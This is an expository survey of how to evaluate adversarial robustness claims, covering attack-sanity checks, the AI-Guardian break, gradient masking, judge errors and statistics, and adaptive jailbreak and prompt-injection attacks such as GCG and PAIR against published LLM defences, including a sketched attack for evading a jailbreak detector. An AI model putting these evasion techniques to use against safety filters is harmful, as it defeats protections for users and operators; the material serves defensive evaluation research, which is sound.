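An attack can fail because no adversarial input exists within the budget, or because the attack doesn't work. Both kinds of failure raise the measured robust accuracy, so an evaluator has to rule out a broken attack before reporting the figure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made a checklist from the most common mistakes in earlier evaluations. They warn that a useless defence can pass every check and that some of the strongest defences fail a few. A failed check is therefore only a reason to investigate the attack.

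### Eight checks in order

The checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

1. Attack the undefended model with the same settings. The attack should break nearly every input. If it doesn't, the code has a bug or the settings are too weak. If the defence has several parts, remove only the part meant to give protection and attack again. If the model still resists, another part is blocking the attack. If the defence is random, the attack should also succeed when the evaluator fixes the random draw.
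2. Remove the perturbation limit. A budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so success should reach 100%. A lower figure means that the attack is missing inputs that certainly exist. For a language model, an embedding attack serves the same purpose.
3. Raise the budget in steps, for example 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64/255, and plot the accuracy. A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one does, so success should never fall. If it falls, or if accuracy levels off well above zero, the search is getting stuck. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) shows a healthy curve, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 dropping steadily to zero under seven steps of PGD.
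4. Compare attack families image by image. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradient and run a score-based attack, and a score-based attacker could ignore the scores and use only labels. With enough queries, each should therefore do at least as well as the attacker with less information. If Square Attack breaks images that PGD doesn't, the model is probably masking its gradient. If RayS breaks images that Square Attack doesn't, the scores are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, which should succeed less often than any real attack.
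5. Try adversarial inputs from the undefended copy on the defended model. If they succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack is broken. Inputs that the copy misclassifies with high confidence transfer best.
6. Plot the attack's loss at each step for a few images. It should improve and then level off. A loss that never moves suggests a vanished gradient, and one that is still improving at the end means that the attack needs more steps. Doubling the steps should not raise the success rate. If the defence rewrites scores, the evaluator should also plot the true margin from the undefended copy.
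7. Compare the adaptive attack with the plain one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the plain attack, so the adaptive attack should break at least as many inputs. If it breaks fewer, something added to it is getting in the way.
8. Build a version of the defence with a known hole and run the whole evaluation on it. If the evaluation reports that this version is robust, its result for the real defence is worthless.

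### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2023, failed several of these checks in its own paper. The service overwrites some pixels of each image with a secret pattern before classifying it. Its developers train the network f to give the normal label for an ordinary image and a different label, according to a secret shuffle, for an image with the pattern. The service then reverses the shuffle:

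answer = P⁻¹(f(M·x + (1 − M)·Z))

The mask M is 1 for pixels the service keeps and 0 for pixels it overwrites, Z is the pattern, and P is the shuffle. An attacker may know f and query the service for its logits, but doesn't know M, Z or P.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) lists warning signs of broken attacks in the original evaluation of AI-Guardian. In that evaluation, attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when they could replace the central 90% of the image. This is barely possible, since the network would have to classify images by their borders. Attacks also succeeded less than 30% of the time with changes of up to 2.0, twice the range of pixel values. That is impossible, because the attacker could substitute a picture of another class. Success rates also fell as the perturbation budget grew. On MNIST, Auto-PGD's success rate fell from 20% at a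 budget of 0.75 to less than 10% at 1.0.

The numbers revealed that the attacks were broken but not how to repair them. Carlini's solution was to recover the three secrets and then attack the model as if it had none:

- The mask: changing a pixel that the service overwrites leaves the logits exactly as they were. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one black image and 784 copies with a single lit pixel reveal the whole mask in 785 queries.
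- The shuffle: the network has learned two labels for each class, so a small change moves an image to its shuffled label more easily than to any other. Ten steps of gradient descent for each pair of classes showed which label this was, without any queries to the service.
- The pattern: Carlini adjusted a trial pattern by gradient descent until the network's logits matched those of the service. This step could reuse the answers from the mask search.

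Carlini tested each stage on 100 models and recovered the secret every time. On the models that AI-Guardian's designers released, the complete attack reduced accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 0.25. It made the model output a chosen wrong label 92% of the time.

The designers argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the secret, but they never tried to extract it with queries. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't learn it from the service's answers. Under that rule, an evaluator of Dashed Line Defense should assume that the attacker knows its settings.

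### A front end that hid the gradient

False robustness can also arise without any secret or obvious numerical fault. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network, or front end, before an image classifier. The front end has a skip connection that carries the original image past its other layers, so its output stays close to its input. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples, with a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

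They also combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every prediction or gradient. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The classifiers behind the front ends had already undergone adversarial training with a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | Single model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
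| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Images made by attacking the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The robust accuracy of 90.8% should have raised suspicion, because the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1%. Boytsov and colleagues used several checks to trace the gap to gradient masking.

They first raised the budget. Accuracy fell much more slowly than on ordinary adversarially trained models and was still above zero at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker choose any image.

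They then compared attack families on two ResNet-18 models. The first, with ordinary training and a front end, kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but only 1% under Square Attack and 5% under a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from returned scores. On the second, which was adversarially trained and had no front end, PGD was stronger than the version that estimates gradients, as is normal. Accuracy was 42% under PGD and 53% under the other version.

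Finally, they bypassed the front end. Because its output is almost the same as its input, an attacker can leave it out when calculating the gradient. This reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. The last row of the table comes from an even simpler attack, which generates images using the classifier alone and submits them to the full model.

The random ensemble made the problem harder to detect because it also weakened Square Attack. An evaluator who relied on Square Attack to reveal gradient masking would have seen accuracy fall by less than two points. AutoAttack's random mode doesn't include Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it.

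They also checked whether AutoAttack fails on ensembles in general. They built an ensemble from three different architectures without front ends. Its members kept 30% accuracy on average when attacked separately. AutoAttack reduced the ensemble to 29%, so the random choice alone was not enough to defeat the attack.

A search for numerical faults found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient entries were small, as in an ordinary model. An evaluator who checked only for vanished gradients would have passed this defence.

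### Automatic warning signs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned some of these checks into six measurements that software can make around a gradient attack:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component when computing the gradient |
| Stability | The loss varies by 10% or more on average among 100 points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random draws |
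| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Convergence | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer | The image fools the copy under attack but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unlimited attack | It fails without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

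The evaluator takes the first two measurements on about ten images before running the attack, and the next three afterwards. If the measurements reveal no problem with the attack and it still fails, the evaluator tries the unlimited attack.

On a network with defensive distillation, the original attack triggered the gradient and unlimited-attack warnings, which would have revealed the vanished gradient. Silent success came from a programming error in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, which returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. The error affected 23% of images in the test of the k-winners-take-all network and 33% in the test of a defence that transforms images at random.

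The measurements also showed a weakness in the ratio loss. One defence gave nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, so the loss divided by a number close to zero. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was 20% with the ratio loss and 2% with cross-entropy. An evaluator should therefore try more than one loss, even when one is unaffected by scaling.

Pintor and colleagues then used Auto-PGD to test six defences published at leading conferences. Without a perturbation limit, the attack failed on all ten test images for one defence and on two to five of ten for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but we can't tell from them how much lower the accuracy at 8/255 would be under a better attack.

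These measurements are designed for gradient attacks. If a rewriting rule trapped a score-based attack, the attack would still pass the convergence test because its loss has stopped changing. In that case, comparing attack families and plotting the true margin are more useful.

### Planting an adversarial input

The binarisation test gives the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe four steps for each test image:

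1. Draw random images well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run them through the defended network and record the values that enter its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner images and one for those at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

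The images at the limit are within the budget and have a different label from the unaltered image, so at least one adversarial input exists. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of test images. They also try about as many random images as the attack makes queries. If the random images succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make it harder by using more inner images or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the images at the limit.

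Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks have broken. Eleven of the evaluations failed. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted input only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100%. The same changes cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

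The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its predicted label rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted problem can't reveal this, because the modified network always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test can also fail an attack that is good enough, as four of the attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%.

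For an output-reshaping defence, the evaluator has to keep the reshaping step after the new last layer, or the test covers only the network without its defence. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so that its logits span the same range as the original layer's, since very large or small logits can make an attack fail. The modified network has only two classes, so the basic ratio loss, which needs at least three, can't be used without changes.

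A defence that rejects suspicious inputs needs two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted inputs. In the second, the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. For one such defence, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

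### How much a failed adaptive attack proves

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tested adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the thirteen defences they broke had passed such tests, partly because designers often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

The weight of a failed attack depends on how likely it was to succeed against a weak defence. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the defence is robust, and s the probability that the attack would break it if it were not. After a failed attack, the probability that the defence is robust is

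p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Let p be the probability, before the attack, that the defence is robust, and let s be the probability that the attack would succeed if the defence is not robust. Suppose p is 10%, a reasonable guess given how many defences have been broken. A failed attack then raises the probability that the defence is robust to 18% if s is 50% and to 69% if s is 95%, but barely changes it if s is 4%. A second attack adds little evidence if it resembles the first, because both would probably fail for the same reason.

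The jailbreak detector in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how small s can be. It uses the token probabilities to recognise attacks and doesn't change them. It takes the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply and feeds these 250 values to a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. On Llama 2, it flagged 99.75% of successful GCG prompts and at most 0.25% of harmless ones.

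Candogan and colleagues built an adaptive attack by adding a penalty to the GCG loss. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution was from the average for harmless prompts. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. With the penalty, it failed on every harmful request within 500 steps, using two random seeds. They suggest that producing a harmful reply with natural-looking probabilities is "quite challenging, if not impossible".

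The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Individual harmless prompts had divergences between 0.03 and 0.62. Ordinary GCG prompts already fell within that range, with divergences between 0.2 and 0.5, yet the detector caught nearly all of them. The detector must therefore rely on something else, so reducing the divergence won't necessarily fool it. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could minimise it without producing a successful attack.

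The attack also did worse than ordinary GCG, which is the same attack with the penalty's weight set to zero. Ordinary GCG does elicit harmful replies, but the attack with the penalty elicited none, so there was no successful jailbreak on which to test the detector.

Other results in the same paper suggest that evasion is possible. On the Vicuna model, a detector trained only on GCG prompts and harmless ones caught none of the successful prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable text. The main Vicuna detector was trained on examples of every attack type in the test and still missed 21% of successful PAIR prompts.

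A better adaptive attack would use the detector's own score. For a support vector machine of this kind, the score s(H) is a smooth function of the 250 log-probabilities H, so the attacker can minimise

GCG loss + λ × max(0, s(H))

where a positive score means that the detector flags the prompt. The attack could start from a suffix that already elicits a harmful reply and raise λ slowly from zero. The evaluator should record separately whether each reply is harmful and whether the detector flags the prompt.

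Another test in the paper suggests an easier attack to try. When Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is", false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. Adding the same instruction to a jailbreak might also make the detector less likely to flag it.

Neither attack has been tried, so the evaluator should first run them against a detector with a known weakness. One way to create this weakness is to raise the detector's threshold until half of the ordinary GCG prompts pass. An attack that can't evade even this loosened detector is broken, and its failure at the normal threshold is no evidence of robustness.

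## Comparing attack families on equal terms

The success rates of working attacks are often not comparable, which makes it hard to tell which attack is strongest and how robust the defence is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published test on Llama 2 13B in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation had sampled 392 replies per prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG had produced a single reply. A prompt that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the test can't show which attack is better.

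### What has to be equal

Two success rates are comparable if both attacks faced the same system under the same conditions:

- Inputs: both attacks should start from the same images or requests. Some published sets of harmful requests contain harmless ones, which a model may answer without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests in a category about political activity and found only one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy.
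- Permitted changes: for images this is the perturbation budget. For text it is the length of the suffix and the tokens it may contain, since some GCG software allows tokens that no user could type.
- Access: an attack that uses gradients has an advantage over one that reads only labels. Comparing the two measures what the extra access is worth, but not which search method is better.
- Success criterion: the same judge should apply the same rule to the same number of replies.
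- Cost: both attacks should have the same budget, in the same unit.

Small differences in set-up also change an attack's success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt template, permitted tokens and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. An evaluator who copies a baseline from another paper can therefore mistake a difference in set-up for an effect of the defence.

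### Counting the cost

GCG usually runs 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, which takes 256,000 forward passes (computing an output) and 500 backward passes (computing a gradient). PAIR uses a second model to write up to 60 prompts and reads the reply to each. Beyer and colleagues count this as 60,000 forward passes plus the work of the judge, assuming 500 tokens for each prompt and each reply.

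Passes are a poor common unit, because one of GCG's passes processes a whole prompt and one of PAIR's produces a single token. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model weight for each token. If GCG processes 100 tokens per candidate and all models have 8 billion weights, the costs per request are:

| Unit | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the service | 1 | up to 60 |
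| Forward passes | 256,000 | 60,000 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 0 |
| Arithmetic operations | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 × 10¹⁵ |

If the attacker searches on a private copy of the model, GCG needs only one query. PAIR then needs 60 times as many queries, but GCG needs about 400 times as much computation. PAIR's computation figure leaves out the text that its models read, but even if that figure were tripled, GCG would still need more than 100 times as much. An operator who blocks suspicious users should compare the attacks by queries, while a developer who publishes the weights should compare them by computation.

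Query counts also leave out the work an attacker does besides querying. MCG, the best score-based attack in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, needs few queries partly because it uses surrogate models, which someone has to train. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, took training data into account by giving the attacker between 1% and 100% of the defence's training images. The attacker labelled these images by querying the defence, then used them to train a surrogate. All nine defences faced the same attackers, and seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

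Tailoring an attack to a defence costs human time, but the attacker pays for it only once. If tailoring costs F, running the attack costs c per input and the attacker has N inputs, then

cost per input = F/N + c

If an attack takes 40 hours to tailor to a defence and 6 minutes to run on each input, attacking a single input takes just over 40 hours, but attacking 1,000 takes about 8 minutes per input. An evaluation should therefore report the tailoring time, F, and the running time per input, c, separately. It should also give every attack a similar amount of tuning, because a new attack tuned for a week will usually beat an old one at its default settings.

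### Success at every budget

Suppose one attack breaks 60% of inputs within 100 queries and 65% within 10,000, while another breaks 15% within 100 and 95% within 10,000. The first is the greater threat to a service that blocks users after 100 queries, and the second to a service without a limit. Plotting each attack's success rate against its budget shows which is stronger at each limit. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG achieves substantial success rates with far fewer than its usual 500 rounds, so reporting only the success rate at 500 makes the attack seem to need more rounds than it does.

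The evaluator can draw most of this curve from one long run by recording the number of queries at which the attack first succeeds on each input. But some attacks need a separate run for each query limit. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the planned number of queries, so the first 100 queries of a long run may be weaker than a run planned for 100.

Measures that combine query counts with success rates can mislead. Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a network is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images with 100 queries each and uses its full budget of 10,000 queries on each of the rest. If the average covers only successes, this measure is 100/0.5 = 200. But the attack used 5,050,000 queries in total, or 10,100 per success.

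### The per-input worst case

The curves describe the attacks. To measure the defence, the evaluator takes the per-input worst case over all the attacks, as AutoAttack does. Here are invented results for ten inputs:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | | | broken |
| 3 | broken | | | broken |
| 4 | broken | broken | | broken |
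| 5 | | broken | | broken |
| 6 | | broken | | broken |
| 7 | | broken | broken | broken |
| 8 | | | broken | broken |
| 9 | | | broken | broken |
| 10 | | | | |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The defence protects at most 10% of the inputs, because an attacker could try all three attacks, which together break nine of the ten. Each attack alone breaks only four, so reporting either the average or the best single attack would overstate robustness as 60%. Leaving out any one attack would raise the apparent robustness to 30%, because each breaks two inputs that the others don't.

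Published tables often give only a separate failure rate for each attack. The worst-case rate, which counts a request as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it, lies between the highest of these rates and their sum. Dang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 3% over seven attacks for their defence on Llama 3.1 8B, with separate rates of 11%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 0%. If all seven attacks used the same requests, the worst-case rate is between 11% and 21%, well above the average.

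Running three attacks also takes more resources than running one. To test whether a varied set of attacks is better than a single attack, an evaluation should give the single attack the set's combined budget. When testing whether the defence is robust, the extra resources matter only if they exceed what a real attacker could use.

### Several replies per prompt

Language models add another way to spend a budget, which is to send the same prompt again. If each reply is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n tries is

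1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula applies to a single prompt. For a set of prompts, the evaluator has to calculate it for each one and then average, because the average of p is not enough. Compare two models that both give harmful replies 20% of the time:

| | 1 reply | 10 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| One prompt in five always works, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |

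Changing the temperature can make a model like the second behave more like the first. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 decoding settings on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because many prompts that almost never worked at lower temperatures worked occasionally at higher ones. An evaluator who samples one reply per prompt could therefore find that a temperature-based defence has no effect when it has made the model easier or harder to break with repeated attempts.

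Repeated sampling is also a useful baseline for more complicated attacks, because a jailbreak that can't beat it has added nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once in 50 replies. The prompts came from an earlier study, in which the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

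The evaluator doesn't need a new test for each value of n. If k of N sampled replies to a prompt are harmful, the probability that a random n of them include at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 harmful replies among 50, the probability for 10 replies is 36%.

### Errors of the judge

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. With one reply per prompt, the measured rate is on average

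measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Using the same judge everywhere does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures arise if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

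Judges make different errors on different systems and attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found that their verdicts differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could skew judges' preferences between two replies by up to 98%. A defence such as SafeDecoding makes replies more likely to begin with an apology, so some of its measured benefit could come from the judge's reaction to the apology.

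If the evaluator knows both error rates, the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems above, this is 0.30/0.60 = 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. To find the rates, people have to label some replies from each combination of attack and defence. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies for every new method.

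The correction does not work for attacks that keep the best of many replies, because each extra reply is another chance for a false success. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, 392 harmless replies per prompt would produce at least one false success on 98% of prompts, so someone should check the reply behind each reported success.

### Uncertainty from a small sample

Many evaluations of language models use 40 to 160 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%. If an attack fails on all 100 inputs in a test, its true success rate could still be 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

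A common choice for the interval is Wilson's, where p is the measured rate, n the number of inputs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) use the 95% Wilson score interval in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. For 29 successes on 300 requests, the interval runs from 6.8% to 13.5%.

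When two tests use the same inputs, the evaluator should compare the results input by input. Bayoumi and colleagues let an attacker try ten times per request against two defences on the model Qwen2.5 7B. Spotlighting, which marks the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data, failed on 170 of 300 requests. A self-reminder, which repeats the model's safety duties after the user's text, failed on 181. About 124 requests broke both defences, which leaves about 46 that broke only spotlighting and 57 that broke only the self-reminder. If the defences were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time, so this result is no reason to prefer either.

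### Rankings change with the defence

The strongest attack on undefended models may not be the strongest on defended ones. Zheng and colleagues compared the two settings using targeted attacks on ImageNet. Among score-based attacks, MCG was the strongest in both, losing only 10% to 15% of its success rate against defences. Among decision-based attacks, CISA was the strongest on undefended models, but RayS and another random-search method, SFA, were the strongest on defended ones, with success rates above 70% in every case. Two attacks that estimate gradients from labels, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed on every image.

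The same benchmark shows why the worst case should include several attack families. AAA, the score-rewriting defence, greatly reduced the success of score-based attacks, and Zheng and colleagues call it an ideal lightweight defence. They did not run decision-based attacks on AAA because it defends only against score-based attacks, so their results omit RayS, a decision-based attack that AAA barely affects.

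In Dang and colleagues' tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, adding their defence changed which attack was strongest. Without the defence, a Cipher attack, which encodes the request, succeeded on every prompt, while a role-play prompt named AIM succeeded on 43% and ranked fifth of seven attacks. With the defence, Cipher's success rate fell to 1%, and AIM became the strongest attack at 11%. An evaluator who tested the defence using only Cipher, because it was strongest against the undefended model, would have reported 99% protection.

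R2D2, an older training method from *HarmBench*, targets GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, its protection carries over fairly well to AutoDAN, which also tries to elicit a fixed target string, but the model remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on that string. GCG and AutoDAN search in very different ways, yet R2D2 resists both because they share an objective. Testing a defence against ten attacks with the same objective may therefore reveal little more than testing it against one.

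The broadest evidence comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four families:

- Gradient attacks search for replacement tokens, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attack prompts, with a score for each prompt as the reward.
- Search keeps a population of prompts and has a language model vary the best ones.
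- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The main results of the automated attacks were:

| Defence | How it works | Attack family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | Search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Search | above 95% |
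| RPO | Changes the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Changes the prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Retrains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Search | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Search | 71% |
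| MELON | Runs a hidden test | Search | 76% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden test | Reinforcement learning | above 80% |

For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to perform. MELON's figure rose by 19 points, to 95%, when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

These results, whose successes Nasr and colleagues checked by hand, are strong evidence that all twelve defences are weak, but much weaker evidence about which attack family is best. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work, so most pairings of family and defence were not tested. They also set no common budget, since they wanted to know only whether the defences could be broken. In one direct comparison, on selected scenarios, search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. But the human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone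 in the competition broke it, so it is a worst case over many attackers. The comparison also did not equalise the resources that search and the participants used.

The 100% success rate against circuit breakers is far above what GCG achieved, even when Geisler and colleagues used it to maximise the harm of whole replies. The set-ups differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who try again

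Many evaluations still replay a fixed set of attack prompts. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that inserts punctuation at chosen places in the prompt. They covered 22 types of attack and 33 models. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). They say this measures robustness against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and they claim none against one who knows its rule. Dang and colleagues also sent the same prompts to the model with and without their defence.

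Such a test supports the limited but useful claim that the defence stops people who copy known jailbreaks. It can't measure much more, because replayed prompts work poorly outside the system they came from. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the prompts that had broken a defended Qwen model also worked when sent once to a Llama model with the same defence.

Bayoumi and colleagues compared a fixed set of prompts with an attacker who could try ten times. A language model wrote each new prompt after reading the previous replies. The layered defence combines spotlighting and a self-reminder with a final step in which the model checks its own reply. The figures are success rates on 300 requests:

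| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, ten tries | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On the Llama model, the fixed prompts showed no significant difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting. When the attacker had ten tries, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have chosen the weaker defence.

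Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra tries. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker broke 48 with the layered defence in place and 41 when Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase was smaller than the formula for repeated tries would predict because some requests never broke. If every request had broken 34% of the time on the undefended Qwen model, ten tries would have broken 98% of them.

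The smallest increases could partly be errors by the classifier that judged the replies, because it had up to ten chances to make a mistake in one condition and only one in the other. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that comparisons between their conditions are safe because the same classifier scored everything, but that doesn't remove this difference. With a false positive rate of 1%, nine extra harmless replies would add about 8 points to the layered defence's rate on Llama, as much as the whole increase of 7.7 points. Refusals are easy to grade, so classifier errors probably added less than that, but confirming this would take a check by hand. The increases of 35 points or more on Qwen are too large to explain this way, unless the false positive rate was much higher.

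Bayoumi and colleagues call their attacker adaptive, although it didn't know which defence it faced and so never used an attack designed for that defence. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on the share of requests that an attacker with ten tries and a small language model can break. The attacks needed modest compute, about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card and 165 hours for all eight runs.

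### Automated tailoring

Evaluators have often skipped tailored attacks because an expert had to write each one by hand. That excuse is getting weaker as AI agents become able to write attacks themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measurement of this ability. It gave agents the paper and code of a defence for image classifiers and asked them to break it. The agent that did best on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research code. Another agent broke 21% of the real implementations. These agents used models available in early 2025, so their scores are a lower bound on what agents can do now.

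*Claudini* (2026) instead asked agents to invent better search algorithms for GCG-style attacks. An agent reads a library of more than 30 existing attacks and their results, writes a new one, tests it within a fixed amount of computation and repeats. Against an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out harmful requests, compared with less than 50% for existing ones. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the best new algorithm, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, reached 100%, while the best existing one reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

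For the OpenAI model, the search ran 100 trial algorithms with a budget of 10¹⁵ operations each, or 10¹⁷ in total. A single attack in the final test had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷. Finding the algorithm therefore took about a third of the computation of using it once, excluding the computation used to run the agent. In the formula above, F is now smaller than c.

*Claudini* argues that evaluations of defences should include this kind of automated search as a minimum. That is reasonable for a developer who has the weights, but the agents need a good starting point and a good objective. Most of their progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and they did much worse without the library. They also minimised the loss on a fixed target string, so an agent could use its whole budget improving the wrong attack if the defence shifts token probabilities. For such a defence, the evaluator should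 give the agent Geisler and colleagues' objective instead.

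## Checking three published evaluations against their own tables

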